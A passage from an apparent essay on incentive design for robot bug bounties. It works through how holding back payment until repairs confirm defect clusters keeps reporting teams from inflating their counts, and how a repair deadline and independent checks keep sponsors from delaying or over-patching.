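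Finally, the sponsor could hold back most of the money until a repair confirms the grouping. Suppose it pays $20 per cluster up front and $80 after the repair. With glare in nine bins, the sweeper's 11 clusters earn $220 up front. The repairs then reveal three causes, so the sponsor owes another $240, minus the $160 it advanced for eight false clusters, and the total is again $300. A larger advance wouldn't work as well. At $50 per cluster, the sweeper would receive $550 up front, and the $150 still due wouldn't cover the $400 overpayment. The sponsor could ask for the difference, but a team that had signed up under a throwaway identity could disappear.

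This arrangement gives the sponsor a reason to delay repairs, or to use one broad patch that makes several causes look like one. A deadline would help with delays. For example, if the sponsor hasn't repaired a defect within 90 days, it would pay the rest according to the current clusters. To discourage overly broad patches, someone independent could check that the robot still does its ordinary work after each repair, much as DARPA's organizers tested patched programs.
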